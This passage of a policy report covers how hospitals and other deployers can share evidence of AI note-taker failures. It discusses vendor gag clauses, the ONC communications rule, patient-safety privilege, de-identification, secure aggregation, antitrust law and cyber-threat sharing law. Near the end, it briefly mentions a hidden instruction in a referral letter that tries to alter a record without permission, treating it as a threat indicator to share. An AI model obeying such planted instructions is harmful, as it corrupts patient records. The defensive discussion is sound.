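The GovAI Coalition excludes companies from activities that may involve procurement but admits them to most others. According to the coalition's *Join the Coalition*, this protects vendors, who might otherwise be disqualified from later contracts. A separate industry committee, described in the coalition's *Committees & Working Groups*, helps vendors document and present their products. These arrangements are sensible for buying software, but a city that wants to discuss a product's failures would also need a meeting that no vendor attends.

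The forty hospitals could split each monthly call in two. For the first forty minutes, they would talk among themselves and agree on which problems look real. The vendor's engineers, but not its sales staff, would then join for twenty minutes, and the chair would present the problems without saying which hospital had raised them. At the start of the next call, the engineers would report what they had found, alongside the hospitals' own test results. If the vendor refused to send anyone, the hospitals could still hold the first forty minutes on their own.

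## Contracts, legal privilege and privacy

A hospital's lawyer will want to check what the hospital has promised the vendor before it describes a wrong dose to other customers. Many customers make such promises by accepting standard terms, sometimes just by clicking a box.

### What AI contracts forbid

PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA* (2026) covers an AI note-taker that PointClickCare resells from Nabla. Customers may not "disclose to any third party the results of any benchmarking or performance testing". This probably stops a hospital that plays the warfarin script to the tool 20 times from telling others that it got three doses wrong, although the script results are the most useful evidence the hospital has. It probably doesn't stop a pharmacist from telling a colleague elsewhere about one wrong dose.

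Since the 1980s, software companies have used contract terms that bar customers from publishing test results without permission. Lawyers call them DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests made Oracle's database look slow. In 2003 a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from using one because its wording misled customers about their rights, but other companies kept theirs.

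The PointClickCare addendum also makes customers responsible for finding the tool's errors, and they must cover PointClickCare's losses if somebody sues over a death or injury that the tool's output caused. PointClickCare keeps no audit logs of customers' use, and the system permanently deletes transcripts after a period the customer chooses. A hospital that chooses a short period to protect patients' privacy may therefore lose its only proof of a failure. PointClickCare and Nabla may keep recordings to improve their products after removing anything that identifies the patient.

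Other terms are vaguer. ClinicallyAI's *Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its clinical-notes service to "build, train, benchmark, or improve" any AI model or competing product. The company probably meant to stop rivals, but a cautious lawyer might worry that the clause also covers a hospital that runs the same 50 scripts on two AI note-takers every Monday.

Some agreements restrict sharing less. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* gives customers ownership of the output, and its list of restrictions does not ban publishing test results. The version captured in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, still gives customers ownership of all output. A customer that owns the sentence "Warfarin 5 mg daily" can presumably show it to others. Sharing the vendor's replies is riskier, because the older OpenAI terms treat as confidential anything that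 a recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential, which could easily include an engineer's private explanation of a fault.

Contracts that forbid criticism outright seem to be rarer. According to RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015), lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of contracts for electronic health records had never seen a true ban on disparagement. Customers could complain in public, but got into trouble if they broke the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property. Those terms can still make a complaint less useful, because other customers can do little with one that lacks a screenshot, a test result or the vendor's explanation.

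### Gag clauses in health records

Hospitals had this problem with electronic health records long before they bought AI note-takers. The sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda described it in the Journal of the American Medical Association in March 2009. According to Penn Medicine's summary of their article, vendors relied on a doctrine that treats clinicians as "learned intermediaries", who should notice and correct the software's mistakes. In one case, a trauma team caught a program miscalculating the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been liable for any harm.

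Koppel also found that most contracts prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing problems with the software, even to other customers using the same product. Koppel and Kreda accepted that vendors should not be held responsible for misuse, or for medical circumstances that nobody could have foreseen.

The American Medical Informatics Association called hold-harmless clauses unethical, CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) reported. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine also warned that gag clauses contributed to gaps in knowledge about the safety of health software, according to Healthcare Dive.

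For Politico's *Doctors barred from discussing safety glitches in US-funded software* (2015), a reporter collected 11 contracts from health providers in three states, covering six large vendors. Ten of them contained clauses that a vendor could use to keep much of a provider's experience with the product secret, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts*. Vendors replied that the clauses protected only their intellectual property and that they rarely invoked them. That may well be true, but a clause can keep a hospital quiet even if the vendor never invokes it, because the hospital's lawyer will read it and advise silence.

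Researchers also faced limits on what they could publish. The law firm Corboy & Demetrio (2016) describes a study of how eight record systems displayed test results. None met all the study's criteria, and many had flaws that could seriously harm patients. The study did not name the systems, so hospitals reading it could not tell whether theirs was among them. In *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, a 2018 survey of specialists in clinical computing, only one in five said they could publish screenshots without restriction.

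### The 2020 rule

Congress acted against gag clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The rule that carries out this part of the Act, 45 CFR 170.403, has applied since 30 June 2020. It binds companies whose health software has a certificate from the programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency. As eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* sets out, these companies may not restrict communication about six subjects:

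- how usable the software is
- how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- the developer's business practices in exchanging health data
- how a customer has used the software

ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) interprets these subjects broadly. Customers may discuss workarounds, their own customisations, and ways the software did not work as the developer promised. The developer may still impose some limits. The table applies them to the warfarin case, assuming for now that the note-taker has a certificate.

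| What the hospital wants to share with other customers | What the vendor may do |
|---|---|
| The doctor's account of the wrong dose | Nothing, if the account is true |
| The hospital's own settings and its workaround | Nothing, unless sharing them reveals the vendor's intellectual property |
| A screenshot of the draft | Limit the number to what the problem requires, and forbid changes other than notes and resizing |
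| The algorithm or other workings that users don't see | Forbid it |
| Something the hospital learned only by helping to test an unreleased version | Forbid it, though not once the product is on sale if it concerns one of the six subjects and no other exception applies |

The limit on changing screenshots is awkward for a hospital that wants to black out a patient's name. The hospital would find it simpler to take the screenshot while running the script, because the script uses an invented patient.

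None of these limits applies when a hospital reports a hazard to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organisation (PSO), and the report may include even the vendor's confidential information. The list does not include other hospitals, so the rule protects a report to a PSO more strongly than a phone call to one of them.

Certified developers may not sign, renew or enforce a contract that breaks the rule. They can leave an old clause in place until the contract is renewed or changed, but must tell customers in writing every year that they won't enforce it. ONC began enforcing these requirements only in April 2021, according to ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification*. Developers have also had to confirm their compliance twice a year, as ASTP/ONC's *Attestations Condition and Maintenance of Certification Requirements Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025)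 explains.

The government cut back the certification programme in October 2026 but seems to have left this protection alone. The new rule removes 14 of the criteria for certifying software and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The table of contents of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists five sets of conditions for developers, but not the one on communications. Most of the changes take effect at the end of December.

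Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that certified health IT developers will no longer have to supply model cards for AI tools that support clinical decisions. Hospitals will have less information from vendors and will depend more on information from other hospitals.

### Does the rule cover a stand-alone AI tool?

The rule against gag clauses usually doesn't cover AI note-takers. ONC's guide limits it to certified developers and their conduct relating to certified products. Certification is voluntary, and the programme has no obvious category for software that turns a conversation into a note. A start-up that sells only a note-taker may never apply for certification, in which case the rule would not stop it from putting gag clauses in its contracts.

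The position is less clear when a company sells both a certified record system and an uncertified AI tool. PointClickCare's addendum treats the note-taker as an optional extra with its own terms. If the note-taker has no certificate, the ban on sharing test results probably still applies, even if the record system that stores the notes is certified. The hospital could argue that it is describing its experience of the record system, which displayed the wrong dose, but that argument is weak if the system displayed exactly what the note-taker sent.

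Banks and city governments have no such rule. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms that prevent reviews, but only in standard contracts that a business imposes on individuals. Outside health care, an organisation's freedom to share evidence of failures depends almost entirely on the contract it negotiates.

### Screenshots before and after

In *Electronic health record "gag clauses" and the prevalence of screenshots*, Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023) tested whether the 2020 rule had changed what researchers publish. They searched for American articles on the usability and safety of health records and counted those with a screenshot of a design or technical problem.

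| | 2015 to 2019 | 2020 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles | 79 | 40 |
| With a screenshot | 6 (7.6%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Without one, but would have benefited | 8 (10.1%) | 8 (20%) |

The share with screenshots did not change. Bapna and colleagues suggest that researchers may not know their rights, or may fear upsetting a vendor their hospital depends on for fixes and upgrades. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* calls for hospital leaders, vendors and journal editors to make these rights better known.

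However, three articles out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 20%, so the study could have missed a doubling. The second period also starts in January 2020, six months before the rule applied and 15 months before ONC enforced it. Some of its articles must have been written even earlier. The apparent doubling of articles that needed a screenshot could also easily be due to chance.

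Journal articles are also a poor guide to what hospitals tell one another. Pharmacists may have spoken much more freely on the phone after 2020, but nobody has measured that. Still, the study makes it unlikely that the rule produced a large amount of published evidence. A network should therefore tell its members exactly what they may share, with examples, rather than assume they have read the regulations.

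### Lawsuits over the failure

Once the contract allows sharing, the lawyer's next concern is that a patient might sue. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, and from outsiders, such as a network, by subpoena. Suppose the hospital emails other customers about the wrong doses in November, and in December another of its patients bleeds after taking a wrong dose. If that patient sues, the email is evidence that the hospital knew of the danger.

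The hospitals that received the email also face legal risk. If one of their patients is harmed in January, a lawyer will ask what they did about the warning. Some hospitals may prefer not to receive alerts for this reason, but that would leave patients less protected. A better defence is to act on the alert and keep a record of what was done.

Legal privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, so a hospital that sends a report through its lawyer usually loses that protection if it sends the same document to thirty-nine other hospitals. The protections that Congress created in 2015 for companies that share cyber threat information don't help with ordinary mistakes, because they were written for attacks.

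US health providers have a better option in the PSO privilege. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protects "patient safety work product", which mainly means material that a provider prepares for a PSO and reports to it, along with the PSO's own analysis. With few exceptions, neither side can obtain this material through discovery or use it as evidence, and freedom of information requests cannot reach it. Here is how the privilege would probably apply to the warfarin case:

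| Material | Privileged? |
|---|---|
| The recording, the AI draft and the signed note | No, they are original records |
| An incident report that state law requires | Usually not |
| An analysis that the hospital writes for its PSO and sends there | Yes |
| What staff say about that analysis at the PSO's confidential meeting | Yes |
| An email to pharmacists at other hospitals, outside the PSO | No |

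The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a patient's lawyer can still get the note, question the doctor under oath and hire an expert to test the tool. Courts have disagreed over documents with two purposes. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not withhold reports that state law required just because it had also sent them to a PSO. In 2024 a federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly, holding that documents could qualify even if the hospital also used them for something else. A careful hospital will keep the reports that state law requires separate from the analysis it writes for its PSO.

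The privilege comes with a duty of confidentiality, which can hinder a fix. A PSO may pass an account to other providers once it has removed names and other direct identifiers. It needs permission from every provider identified, possibly including the doctor who signed the note, before showing the vendor a version that identifies anyone. This is another reason to send the vendor only the script and its results, without the hospital's name.

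A bank or a city cannot use this privilege, because it covers only health providers. A network for other sectors can limit what it might have to hand over in a lawsuit by collecting less information. It could also delete the sender's name 90 days after it finishes its follow-up questions, under a fixed written policy. But it would have to stop deleting as soon as it expected a lawsuit, because destroying evidence at that point can bring heavy penalties.

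### Lawsuits by the vendor, and requests from the public

A vendor might claim that a report reveals a trade secret. US federal law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The vendor's source code fits that definition, and an engineer's confidential explanation of the fault might too, but a wrong dose on a doctor's screen hardly does. The network's analyst should ask how the hospital learned each fact and leave out anything that came from the vendor under a promise of secrecy.

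The vendor could also sue for product disparagement, which is roughly defamation of a product. The vendor generally has to prove that the statement was false, that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored it, and that the vendor lost money as a result. In 1970 the magazine Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a pair of Bose loudspeakers "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall, not about the room. The US Supreme Court ruled for the magazine's publisher in 1984 because the publisher had not lied or been reckless.

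The publisher won, but only 14 years after the review. A hospital can lower its risk by reporting exactly what it saw, such as "three wrong doses in 20 runs on 12 November", which is easier to defend than "this product is dangerous". Many US states also give some protection to honest statements among people with a shared interest, and customers of the same product would probably qualify. The 2020 rule on gag clauses does not prevent these lawsuits, since ONC's guide says that developers may still sue over false statements.

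Public bodies must also consider freedom of information laws. If a city emails other cities about its translation tool, a journalist, a resident or the vendor's rival can request the email. Most of these laws protect trade secrets and personal details, but few let a city withhold an email because it is embarrassing. The law may not cover a network run by a non-profit, but it still covers the city's own copy of the email.

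Public-records laws also help to expose failures. Corboy & Demetrio recount that Politico got its 11 contracts through public-records requests. Without those requests, the gag clauses might have stayed hidden for longer. A public body can reasonably write every report as if a newspaper will publish it, giving the product's name, the error and the test results without guessing who was to blame.

### Removing the patient

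Under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the main US law on health records, a hospital generally can't send a patient's note to a hospital that has never treated that patient just to warn it about software. It can send the note to its patient safety organisation (PSO) under a suitable contract. The privacy rule changed in November 2026. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the changes include faster access for patients to their own records and wider sharing with social services, but these won't help hospitals warn one another.

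The rule no longer applies once the hospital has removed the patient's identity in one of two ways. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Or the hospital can delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, record numbers and voiceprints, provided it knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. Recordings of consultations are especially hard to share because they contain voiceprints.

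The second method also removes every date connected with the patient except the year, and the exact date is the best clue to which version of the model wrote the note. But the hospital can give the date it ran the script, since no real patient was involved. It could also use what HIPAA calls a limited data set, which keeps dates but requires a signed agreement on how the recipient will use it. Or the PSO's analyst could keep the exact time and tell members only that the consultation took place after the update of 9 November.

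Removing identifiers works least well for unusual cases. Suppose a report describes a change in warfarin dose for a pregnant woman of 34 with a mechanical heart valve, in a state of three million people. Perhaps 30,000 people there take warfarin, 300 of them are women in their thirties, and six of those are pregnant. Probably only one had her dose changed that month. The report contains none of the 18 identifiers, but her neighbours could recognise her, as could anyone who knows which hospital treats such patients. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous data by matching his birth date, sex and postcode to the voter roll.

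Staff can write the script so that it doesn't identify the patient. They can leave out the pregnancy and the heart valve if the tool still confuses the doses without them. If the error occurs only with those details, they can keep them but change her age and leave out the state.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is personal if somebody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, rather than because it contains any of a list of 18 identifiers. The EU's highest court held in 2025 that the same data can be personal for an organisation that holds the key to the names but not for one that receives the data without it. Data that a hospital shares with a network could therefore be personal for the hospital but not for the other members, though the network should take advice before relying on this with health records.

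### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Some evidence consists only of counts. For example, a network might want to know how many wrong doses its members found last month, but each hospital is afraid to share its own number. Even in the federated search that the HHS inspector general suggested, somebody sees each hospital's result. Secure multi-party computation methods let several parties calculate a joint result without showing anyone their own figures.

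For example, hospitals A, B and C might find 3, 0 and 5 wrong doses respectively. Each splits its number into three parts. It picks the first two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal its real number. A's parts could be 412, 790 and 801, which add up to 2,003. Each hospital keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
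|---|---|---|---|
| **From A (3 wrong doses)** | 412 | 790 | 801 |
| **From B (0 wrong doses)** | 155 | 620 | 225 |
| **From C (5 wrong doses)** | 938 | 47 | 20 |
| **Sum, last three digits only** | 505 | 457 | 046 |

Each hospital adds up its column and announces the last three digits. The three figures add up to 1,008, and the last three digits of that sum give the total, 8 wrong doses. A has received 155 from B, but this is a random number that doesn't depend on how many wrong doses B found. A can subtract its own 3 from the total and learn that B and C found 5 between them, but not how many each found.

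Under this method, B and C can work out A's number by subtraction if they share what they know. A hospital can also enter a false number without anyone noticing. Repeated totals can reveal a member's number too. If forty hospitals report 8 wrong doses in total for November, and a second calculation for the same month without one of them gives 5, the missing hospital had 3. To prevent this, the network should settle the list of participants before each calculation and never rerun it with one fewer.

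Researchers at MIT tested a more elaborate method, Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM), with six large firms (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020). Each firm encrypted its data before sending it. SCRAM did the arithmetic on the encrypted figures, and the firms had to cooperate to decrypt the result. In the pilot, SCRAM calculated how many firms had adopted each of 171 security measures, and linked the losses from 49 security incidents to the measures that had failed.

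Companies rarely tell anyone what a breach cost them, so persuading six to take part was an achievement, but it doesn't show that hundreds would join. With only six firms, one very large loss could make up most of a total, and the other firms might guess whose it was.

For AI failures, such a calculation suits counts from a check that all the organisations run, such as wrong doses per 200 notes. It can't replace reports, because an analyst who sees only a total of 8 cannot tell whether the patients were all on warfarin. A vendor whose contract forbids customers to disclose test results could also argue that a total discloses them, even though nobody can see which customer each result came from.

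### Wording that would permit sharing

It is easiest to deal with most of these obstacles before signing. A hospital, bank or city could ask for something like this:

> Customer may tell other customers of the Product, and any body that collects reports for them, about any output or behaviour of the Product that Customer has observed. Customer may include its inputs, settings and instructions, its test results, and how often it uses the Product. Customer does not need Vendor's consent. Customer will follow privacy law. It will not disclose source code, or technical documents that Vendor has marked as confidential. If an attacker could exploit a fault, Customer will limit the details it shares for up to 90 days while Vendor fixes it. Vendor will not sue Customer, suspend the service, raise the price or refuse to renew because Customer has shared such information in good faith. This clause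 overrides any conflicting term, including those in an end-user licence.

The words "test results" matter most, because they override bans like the one in PointClickCare's addendum. The third paragraph will be hard to enforce, since a vendor can always give another reason for raising a price, but it gives the hospital a term to cite. The last paragraph may not be enough when two companies supply the product. PointClickCare's customers also accept a licence from Nabla, which PointClickCare has no authority to change, so they would need Nabla's agreement too.

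The hospital should also ask the vendor to announce model changes and to keep logs for at least six months. In return, it can promise to send the vendor every script on the same day that other members receive it.

A small clinic that accepts a vendor's terms online has little chance of getting a clause that lets it share evidence of failures. Large hospital groups can insist on one at renewal, when the vendor most wants them to sign, and public bodies can require one in the tender. The GovAI Coalition already gives its members model contract terms, so a clause added to them would reach hundreds of agencies with little extra work.

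## What competition law allows

A hospital's lawyer may worry about competition law (antitrust law in the US) even if the hospital's contract lets it tell other customers about wrong doses. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Forty customers meeting every month to discuss the same supplier could look like the start of such an agreement.

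The lawyer has two risks to consider. If the hospitals are rivals, they might exchange competitively sensitive information, meaning facts such as prices, costs, wages or plans that could help them coordinate. The hospitals might also act together against the vendor, for example by agreeing to stop buying from it. Sharing a report that the note-taker wrote 5 mg instead of 3 mg involves neither.

Many organisations using the same AI product don't compete for customers, so the first risk mainly concerns rival banks and hospitals in the same town. But even distant hospitals may compete to hire the same specialists, so a network would do best to apply one set of rules to all its members.

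### Exchanging facts

American courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason". The person suing must first show that the exchange probably harms competition in some market. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by lowering costs. If they do, the person suing can reply that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefits. A lawsuit over the warfarin report would probably fail at the first step, because it is hard to see how the report could raise the price of a hospital visit.

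Companies had a similar reason to share facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers promised builders enough cement for a particular job at a maximum price. Builders didn't have to take any of it, and paid less if the market price fell. Some builders signed such contracts with several makers for the same job. If the job needed 1,000 barrels and the price then rose by 50 cents a barrel, a builder with three contracts could demand 3,000 barrels and gain $1,000 on the 2,000 that the job didn't need.

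The cement makers therefore reported these contracts to their association, which sent people to inspect the building sites. It told members what the inspectors found, and members cancelled many deliveries. The Court held that sellers may share facts to protect themselves against fraud, and it found no agreement on prices or production. Hospitals that share the warfarin script are also exchanging facts so that each can protect itself.

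The Court also allowed the cement makers to exchange production figures and past prices, but that part of the ruling is no longer safe to rely on. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to charge the same price, but the Court still ruled against them because a few firms sold most of the boxes in the region, the boxes were all alike, and a firm that knew a rival's price tended to match it.

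In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers phoned one another to check what they were offering customers. The Court said that exchanging information does not always harm competition and can make markets more efficient. It said judges should consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that current prices are the most dangerous kind to exchange.

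Buyers can break the law in the same way as sellers. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused 14 oil companies of holding down salaries by exchanging detailed information about what they paid. A federal appeals court allowed the case to continue, without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. The court was concerned that the information covered current and future pay, that the public could not see it, and that the companies met to discuss it. Hospitals buy both labour and software, so *Todd* is a good reason for them not to discuss wages on the monthly call.

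The Department of Justice has recently taken a strict line on information exchanges between competitors. It sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and Agri Stats, which compiles reports for meat processors. Both companies settled, according to Reuters' *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* (2026). RealPage may no longer use rival landlords' private data to recommend rents, and it may train its pricing algorithms only on data at least 12 months old. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the department has argued in other court filings that sharing information can break the law even without an agreement to fix prices, and that combining companies' figures does not make an exchange safe.

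A network therefore can't avoid antitrust risk in a discussion of prices by removing the hospitals' names. Antitrust law also doesn't require the network to remove names from a report of a wrong dose, though it may have other reasons to do so.

A failure report can contain sensitive facts if the AI product sets prices or makes business decisions. If a bank writes that its credit-scoring tool "approved 40 applicants below our cutoff of 620", the cutoff reveals the bank's lending policy to rivals. The bank could instead write that the tool approved applicants below the cutoff it had been given, and attach a script with an invented cutoff. Landlords who use the same rent-setting software would find it much harder to describe a bad recommendation without mentioning rents, and should talk to a lawyer first.

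### When a warning becomes a boycott

A boycott is an agreement not to deal with somebody. Some boycotts are automatically illegal, and the Supreme Court explained which in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A bulk-buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing, and the member sued. The Court said the boycotts held automatically illegal had mostly involved firms cutting a competitor off from suppliers or customers it needed. Buying cooperatives often save their members money, so expelling a member was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete.

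The ruling helps a network that wants to exclude members who never contribute, because a hospital can easily compete for patients without receiving alerts about its note-taker. It is less helpful to members who want to punish the vendor. If forty hospitals threaten to cancel together unless the vendor cuts its price by a fifth, a court could treat that as price-fixing by buyers, which can be automatically illegal. If they agree to cancel only because they fear for patients, a court would more probably apply the rule of reason, but the hospitals might spend years in court before they won.

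Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, because the Court would not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

A warning that leaves everyone free to decide is much safer legally. In 1980 the American Academy of Ophthalmology called a new operation for short sight experimental and urged doctors and patients to be cautious. Surgeons who performed the operation sued, but a federal appeals court ruled for the Academy in 1989 because it had published an opinion without stopping anyone from performing the operation or paying for it. An alert about wrong doses also leaves hospitals free to decide, and forty hospitals that read it and cancel separately have not made an agreement.

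How a network reaches its opinion also matters. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), companies that sold steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a private safety code that many states and cities adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where a proposal to approve plastic pipes narrowly lost. The Supreme Court denied the largest of these companies the legal immunity that businesses have when they lobby governments.

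A rival of the note-taker's vendor could try something similar in a deployers' network. Denying vendors a vote would not fully prevent this, because some hospital groups invest in AI companies. Members with a stake in the product or a competitor should disclose it and take no part in decisions about alerts.

Lawyers are nervous because of the penalties. A company that wins an antitrust case in the United States can usually collect three times its losses, and it can collect the whole sum from one member of the conspiracy. If a joint cancellation cost the vendor $4 million in profits, a single hospital could have to pay $12 million.

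### The securities firms' test results

American companies once set up an exchange much like the one the forty hospitals need. In the late 1990s, many computer systems stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The Securities Industry Association wanted its nearly 800 member firms to share what they learned about the products they used. It asked the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge an organisation's plan.

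The Department of Justice's *Response To Securities Industry Association's Request For Business Review Letter* (1998) approved two exchanges of information. The association would survey about 35 important software and data companies and pass on their answers. Its members would also share the results of their own product tests, ways of fixing particular products, and information about vendors. The association argued that no firm had enough time or staff to test everything it used. The department accepted that sharing could cut costs and speed up repairs, even if firms could have managed alone.

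The association had promised several safeguards:

- Members would exchange no prices, and facts rather than opinions wherever possible.
- A vendor could see the results for its own products and reply, but could not see its competitors' results.
- Nobody would recommend for or against a vendor's products.
- Each firm would decide for itself what to do, with no collective boycott.

A network of AI deployers could easily copy all of these rules. Letting vendors see only their own results is especially useful, because rival vendors might otherwise use the network to learn about one another. Judging by the eye surgeons' case, the ban on recommendations is stricter than the law requires, and it is awkward when a fault could kill someone. A network could reasonably allow advice such as "Check every warfarin dose before signing", which is about how staff can use the product safely rather than whether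 to buy it.

One part of the department's reasoning fits AI products less well. It thought vendors would advertise the kind of information being shared about them rather than keep it secret, but no vendor will advertise a result like three wrong doses in 20 runs. This difference shouldn't change the answer, because vendors usually compete harder when customers know more about a product's faults. The letter binds only the department, and only if the facts are as the association described them.

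### The official US position

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement in April 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*, such information is typically technical and very different from prices or business plans, so sharing it is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies design the exchange properly. A hospital's report of a wrong dose from an AI product is just as technical, but the statement covers cyber threats, so the hospital can use it only as an analogy.

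Six months later, the department applied the statement to TruSTAR, a platform on which companies could report attacks anonymously and question whoever had sent a report. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements* (2014) describes the safeguards. Members had to be in good standing with government agencies and to certify that they would not exchange sensitive facts such as prices, costs or output levels, or try to coordinate prices. The department concluded that members were unlikely to harm competition and that consumers would probably benefit from cheaper security.

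The agencies have since withdrawn much of their broader guidance:

| Guidance | What it offered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care statements of the 1990s | "Safety zones" for some surveys of prices and wages, and for some joint purchasing | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| Guidelines on collaboration among competitors, 2000 | A general method for judging joint projects | Withdrawn in December 2024 |
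| Statement on cyber threat information, 2014 | Reassurance about technical information on attacks | Apparently still in force |
| New guidelines on collaboration | Unknown | The agencies have not announced any |

The 2014 statement does not appear in Reuters' account of the withdrawn guidance, and neither agency seems to have announced its withdrawal. However, the press release that introduced the statement referred readers to the now-withdrawn 2000 guidelines for the agencies' general approach to information sharing, so the statement has less support than it used to.

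The old safety zones would have helped little with failure reports anyway. The best known covered surveys of prices and wages. An outside body had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. A hospital warning others about a failure involving warfarin can't wait three months, but its warning doesn't disclose prices either. The loss of the safety zones matters more to hospitals that want to compare what they pay for the tool.

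The FTC and the Department of Justice opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026 and took comments until 24 April. Their questions included whether businesses needed guidance on sharing information and data. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what they wanted. Several wanted the safety zones restored. One said that lawyers in many industries had relied on the health care survey rule for nearly thirty years.

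### The EU's 2023 guidelines

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission explains how it applies the ban to rivals in its 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, which include a chapter on exchanging information. The Commission treats some exchanges, such as telling rivals about future prices, as restrictions "by object", so it doesn't have to prove they had any effect. It judges others by their likely effects, considering how detailed, recent and public the information is and how many firms are in the market. A hospital would rarely learn much about its rivals' plans from facts about a supplier's faulty software.

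The Commission treats people who only listen more strictly than many Americans expect. If one bank announces next year's interest rates on a call, the others can be liable even if it happens only once and they say nothing, because the Commission presumes that they will use what they heard. They should object at once, leave if the speaker continues, and make sure the minutes record their objection and any departure. A shared vendor can create the same problem if its salesperson tells one bank about another's plans.

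The guidelines allow customers to bargain together in some cases. The Commission distinguishes open joint purchasing from a secret buyers' cartel, and thinks joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the members' combined share is no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. It also accepts that a purchasing group may threaten to temporarily stop buying during negotiations. These rules may not apply to some public hospitals at all. The EU's highest court held in 2006 that Spain's public health service was not acting as a business when it bought supplies for tax-funded care that was free to patients.

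### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

US companies that share information about attacks have much firmer protection than any of this guidance offers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks a hostile server. They can share these with the government or one another for a cybersecurity purpose. Before sharing an indicator, they must remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat.

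The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators, defensive measures or help with a threat. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanging prices and customer lists. Under the same section, indicators that state and local governments send or receive are exempt from public-records requests. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators if the company followed the Act.

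An ordinary model error almost certainly falls outside the Act, which defines a threat as something that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a computer system or the information on it. The wrong dose damages the patient's record, but the hospital had authorised the note-taker to write the note, so nobody made an unauthorised effort to damage the record.

The hidden instruction in a referral letter is different because the sender is trying to change a record without permission. The hospital could probably share the letter's wording and origin as an indicator, along with a filter that catches similar letters. But the Act would not override the hospital's contract with the vendor, so a ban on disclosing test results might still apply to tests of the flaw.

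Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the Act's current definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that Congress should still update them to include "distillation attacks", which copy a model by collecting its answers. That change would add another kind of attack to the Act, but it would not help organisations share the warfarin note.

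The Act may expire before anyone updates it. It was due to expire after ten years, at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). If Congress doesn't renew it again, protection will continue only for information that companies have already shared under the Act.

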